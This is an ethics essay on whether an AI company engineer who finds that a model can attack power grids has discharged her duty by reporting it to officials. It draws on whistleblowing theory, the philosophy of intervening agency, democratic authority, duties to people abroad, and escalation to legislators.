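|---|---|---|---|
| De George | She must go further only if a further step would probably work | The same, but if officials classify her evidence she may have nothing to show | The same, though she now has a new and perhaps larger harm to report |
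| Davis | She may have done enough, if the agency properly represents the public | She probably hasn't, because the public's representative has kept the public from knowing | She must stop contributing, and perhaps reveal the new project |
| Ceva and Bocchiola | She and her colleagues should press others in the institution to answer | The official has failed in his own duty, and his colleagues should report him | Unclear, unless the agency has misused its powers |

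The last cell shows a weakness in the institutional account. An agency whose job is to attack foreign networks does not misuse its power by asking for a better tool. But the account does recognize that officials have duties of their own, which the other accounts neglect. Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, want an institution's members to have the main responsibility for overseeing it. A junior official who sees the engineer's report shelved is therefore an insider too.

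### Responsibility for what officials choose

Suppose the engineer's report leads an agency to build a stronger version of the model. Someone in the agency, not the engineer, chose to build it. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's principle that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, if the second intends the harm or recklessly risks it.

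According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a second person's choice relieves the first of responsibility only if the second acts from a motive the first didn't supply, is at least reckless about the harm, and isn't pushed to act by threats or legal duties. An official who had wanted a grid-breaking tool for years would be acting from his own motive, but one who wanted it only after reading the engineer's report may have got his motive from her. If he speeds up because he sincerely believes that it will protect the country, he may be merely careless, and then his choice doesn't relieve her. So the better the official's intentions, the more responsibility stays with the engineer. Courts use this rule to decide who is liable for harm that has already happened, and it is a poor guide to what an insider should do beforehand.

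Philosophers have also asked whether someone else's later free choice reduces the first person's moral responsibility, as Michael Zimmerman did in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985). Blomberg argues in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (2023) that it need not. In his main example, which uses characters from the television series *The Wire*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar freely kills him. Blomberg thinks Stringer is as much to blame as if he had fired the gun himself, and that Omar is fully to blame as well.

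On Blomberg's principle, Frisch and Peierls share responsibility for the British bomb project because they wanted it and foresaw that their memorandum might bring it about. The engineer doesn't want an arms race. Blomberg suggests that someone who brings about another's wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence is responsible for it but less than fully to blame, so the engineer can be at fault if she ignored an obvious risk. If she thought about the risk and took reasonable precautions, she has shown none of the ill will or indifference that Blomberg treats as grounds for blame.

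Much then depends on which reactions she could have foreseen. In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a construction worker leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The worker didn't intend this, but he could have known it might happen. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, compares a scientist who publishes a dangerous technique to someone who leaves a pile of stones near people looking for stones to throw through windows. An engineer who sends a working attack on power grids to an agency whose job is to break into foreign networks has done something similar.

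Suppose she sends the same report to a civilian office that only fixes software, and a clerk there sells it to a criminal gang. She knew that some official might be corrupt, but she had no particular reason to expect it here. Honoré's 2005 version of *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with two accidents. If a man wrongfully blocks a footpath and a walker takes a more dangerous route beside a canal and falls in, the man has caused the injury. But if he delays a passenger, who then catches a later plane that crashes, he hasn't caused the passenger's injury, because the delay didn't make a crash noticeably more likely.

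The result of this test depends on how one describes the risk. Honoré asks whether a walker's risk of falling into a canal is different from the risk of being pushed in by a stranger. In both of the engineer's cases, she could have foreseen that "somebody in government will misuse this", but not that "a clerk will sell this to a gang". She can't foresee every detail, so it seems fairest to ask whether she could have expected that general kind of misuse from that office.

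Foreseeing a bad reaction doesn't by itself make it wrong to report. Bazargan-Forward notes that the person who acts first often creates less risk than the person who responds, because the first act does harm only if the second follows. In the invented example from earlier, the report has a 30% chance of causing an acceleration that would add 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Reporting therefore adds 1.5 points, while the official who speeds up adds all 5. The engineer has to weigh her 1.5 points against the good the report is likely to do.

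Bazargan-Forward also argues that the vandal wrongs both the property owner and the construction worker, because he uses the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects. An agency that used the engineer's warning to build a weapon would arguably wrong her in a similar way. But the worker was careless and may still owe the victims compensation or help in preventing the damage. If the engineer was careless about where she sent her report, she may likewise owe help in stopping the agency's project.

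Even if she was careful, she may not have done enough. Her duty was to help prevent a blackout, and the grid can remain as easy to break into as before even if she is blameless for everything the agency did.

### Whether elected governments should decide

People who think the engineer should stop at her report can also appeal to democracy, because voters can elect and remove a president but not an engineer. She has seen one model at one company, whereas officials may know about foreign programmes, the state of the grid and secret plans to defend it. If every insider who disliked a lawful decision tried to defeat it, a few hundred technical staff would set national policy.

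Some writers on research ethics also want to take some of the burden off individuals. Ehni lists informing the authorities as one of four duties that scientists may have when others could misuse their work, along with stopping the research, looking systematically for dangerous uses, and keeping results secret. He considers these imperfect duties, which leave room for judgement about when and how to act. He wants the scientific community and special institutions to relieve individuals of them as far as possible. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* proposes sharing the responsibility with people who can assess the risks more fully and fairly, because scientists have biases and gaps in their knowledge.

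Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, is more sceptical. Some scientists he discusses say that other people should worry about how their discoveries are used. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, for example, said that cruise missiles were "not science but technology and engineering". Douglas replies that most people expect a company that sells household chemicals to consider whether a customer will make illegal drugs with them. He concludes that the division of moral labour excuses scientists from very little. The engineer choosing which office will receive her report is in much the same position as the chemical company.

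The appeal to democracy is strongest when someone answerable to voters has understood the warning and made a decision. Truman heard his advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb and overruled them, whereas Szilard's petition never reached him. An official who ignores the engineer's report hasn't decided anything on the voters' behalf. If the engineer then tells a member of Congress, elected officials can make a decision they didn't know they faced.

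Democratic authority also doesn't oblige her to help build a weapon that the government may be entitled to buy. And if officials keep both the danger and their response secret, voters can't judge either. Still, when accountable leaders have knowingly chosen a lawful course, an insider needs a very strong reason to reveal secrets to stop it, and her belief that they chose badly isn't enough.

### Duties to people abroad

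Ehni divides responsibility into who is responsible, for what, to whom, and why. The usual advice to insiders includes very little about whom they are responsible to. A model that can break into power grids may threaten grids everywhere, and only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Most of the people who could lose power have no vote in American elections, and American agencies don't work for them.

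If the engineer's duty comes from the harm she could prevent, it makes no difference where the victims live. De George's conditions, as given by the Dutch university TU Delft, cover users, innocent bystanders and the public at large, without mentioning nationality. A duty based on complicity would also extend abroad, since her work contributes to a blackout in Karachi as much as to one in Chicago. A duty within an institution is harder to extend to people in other countries, because an AI company answers to its own government and shareholders and hardly at all to people in Pakistan.

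She may reasonably put her own country first, as parents put their own children first. That would justify warning American grid operators a few days before foreign ones, but not giving her government a way to black out a foreign city, because a special duty to protect some people doesn't permit her to endanger others.

She can sometimes protect both groups with one report. If the model exploits a flaw in software that controls power grids in many countries, she can tell the software's maker, and its patch will reach foreign customers too. But there is no patch for a model that might escape human control. Foreigners are safe from it only if her government restrains the company building it, or if several governments agree to restrain all such companies.

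Telling more governments also adds risk, because each one could decide to build the capability, or spies could steal the report from it. The engineer might owe people abroad a warning without owing their governments the attack method.

### When the agency asks for more

Suppose on 2 March the engineer reports her finding to a government office that tests AI models. By 16 March the office has warned grid operators, and they have closed the three holes the model used. The office has also passed the report to an intelligence agency. On 20 April that agency offers her company $40 million to make the model better at finding such holes, and her manager asks her to run the tests.

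Officials have neither ignored nor suppressed her report, and the grid is safer than it was in February. But she warned that one model could black out a region, and now there will be a more capable one. A spy could steal it, and the agency could use it against a foreign city.

She should first find out what the new model is for, since defenders might have a good reason to want a stronger model, which finds security holes that the present one misses. If the contract requires the agency to tell the software's makers about every hole within 90 days, a common deadline in the software industry, building the stronger model could reduce the risk, but if the agency may keep the holes secret for as long as it likes, the company is helping to make a weapon.

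If the contract allows the agency to keep them secret, the engineer could hardly claim to be surprised. After the reports that the NSA was using Mythos, anyone who gives a finding like hers to an office that works closely with spies should expect the spies to take an interest. She might still have been right to report in March, because three holes that an attacker could have used are now closed.

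Davis's account would require her to refuse to run the tests, since her own work would now strengthen the weapon. De George's would require her to ask whether anybody could stop the contract and whether she had the documents to persuade them. Someone who believes in democratic authority would ask who had approved the contract. An agency can sign a $40 million contract without the president hearing about it, and the congressional committees that oversee the agency may not know that the project began with a safety warning.

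So her report of 2 March hasn't discharged her duty. She should object in writing, decline the tests and try to make sure those committees know. If they learn all this and approve the contract anyway, she has probably done what she can be expected to do through government, though she could still refuse to take part.

If she is the only person who can run the tests, her refusal might delay the project by months. If her company has twenty testers, one of them could take over within a week. Refusing would then do little to reduce the danger, but it would keep her from adding to it. She could also lose her job, and with it any chance to see what the next model can do.

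### What makes a report enough

The example suggests four conditions under which an insider can stop after telling officials:

- The recipient is able to reduce the danger and willing to do so.
- The recipient doesn't gain by racing, or somebody who doesn't gain checks what it does.
- The insider learns within a set time whether officials are acting.
- She has a next step ready, and takes it if they aren't.

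Ability and willingness don't always go together. Officials in the segregated American South had the power to prosecute white people who attacked black people but were routinely unwilling to. In parts of southern Italy where the Mafia ruled, honest officials could not safely investigate it. In late 2026 an American agency that protects civilian networks may be willing to help the engineer, but it has no clear power to stop her company's training run. If a lawyer or a whistleblowing group has tracked what an office did with earlier reports, that record can help her judge whether the office is willing to act.

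A strict rule of independence would have excluded Laird, the defence secretary in 1969, because his department owned the germ weapons. But his request for a review was better evidence of what he wanted than his position was. Independence matters most when an insider can't tell what officials want. Every office in a national government has at least some wish to stay ahead of China, so the engineer can only look for one with less to gain from the model than others.

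The time limit should depend on the danger. Article 15 of the EU directive normally gives authorities three months, which is too long if a training run ends in six weeks. The engineer can work backwards:

latest date for an answer = date of the harm − time to fix the problem − time for the next step to work

If the model will be finished in six weeks, a fix takes three, and a congressional committee would need two to act, the insider should give officials one week to answer. The dates will be rough, and officials may miss them for good reasons, but she should work them out before she sends the report. Otherwise she may keep waiting for an answer until it is too late to do anything else.

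Secrecy makes this condition hard to meet. Officials may be quietly patching the grid and unable to tell her, so silence doesn't prove that nobody is acting. She could look for signs that outsiders can see, such as a new patch from the software's maker. An inspector general or a cleared lawyer could also confirm, without giving details, that somebody is dealing with the problem. If she has neither a sign nor a confirmation by her deadline, she should assume that nobody is acting, because wrongly trusting the officials would do much more harm than asking someone else.

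The insider has a duty to take a further step, such as going from the agency to a committee or a newspaper, only if it would probably do more good than harm and wouldn't require a greater sacrifice than anyone can fairly ask of her. Her duty is therefore not endless. Most people would say that she must risk an awkward meeting, and perhaps her job, to prevent a regional blackout, but fewer would say that she must go to prison for a small chance of preventing it. Colleagues who have seen the same test can share the burden, as long as they agree who will report and don't each assume that somebody else has.

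Her duty can therefore come to an end while the danger remains. She would then have done enough even though the government hadn't.

### Where to go after officials fail

Legislators are usually the best next recipients. They can question the agency in private and cut its budget, and most don't run programmes that would benefit from the model. Some want the country to race, so she should choose a committee that includes members who have questioned the agency before. She should also tell them when she reported and what answer she got, because a legislator can act on a missed deadline without understanding the model.

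A safety institute in another country, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could test the finding without depending on her own government. But British intelligence agencies can work through that institute, so it isn't fully independent of people who might want the capability. An American who knowingly gives a company's trade secrets to a foreign government can also face up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage. It would be safer for her to ask her company or an American agency to share the model with the institute. If they refuse, she can report that specific refusal to legislators.

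Going public puts pressure on everyone at once, including foreign governments whose people are in danger. If officials never answered the insider's confidential report, she could say publicly that a model at her company can attack essential services and that she reported it but got no reply, while leaving out the method and the flaws. Rivals would still learn that the capability exists. Going public is easiest to justify when they probably know that already, or when the harm is so close that no private step could work in time.

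The insider can refuse further work at any stage without revealing anything to a rival. Refusing has the most effect when her skills are scarce or when colleagues refuse with her, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do over the plan to play governments against each other. If she leaves, she should try to keep her freedom to explain why, which Rotblat gave up when he left Los Alamos.
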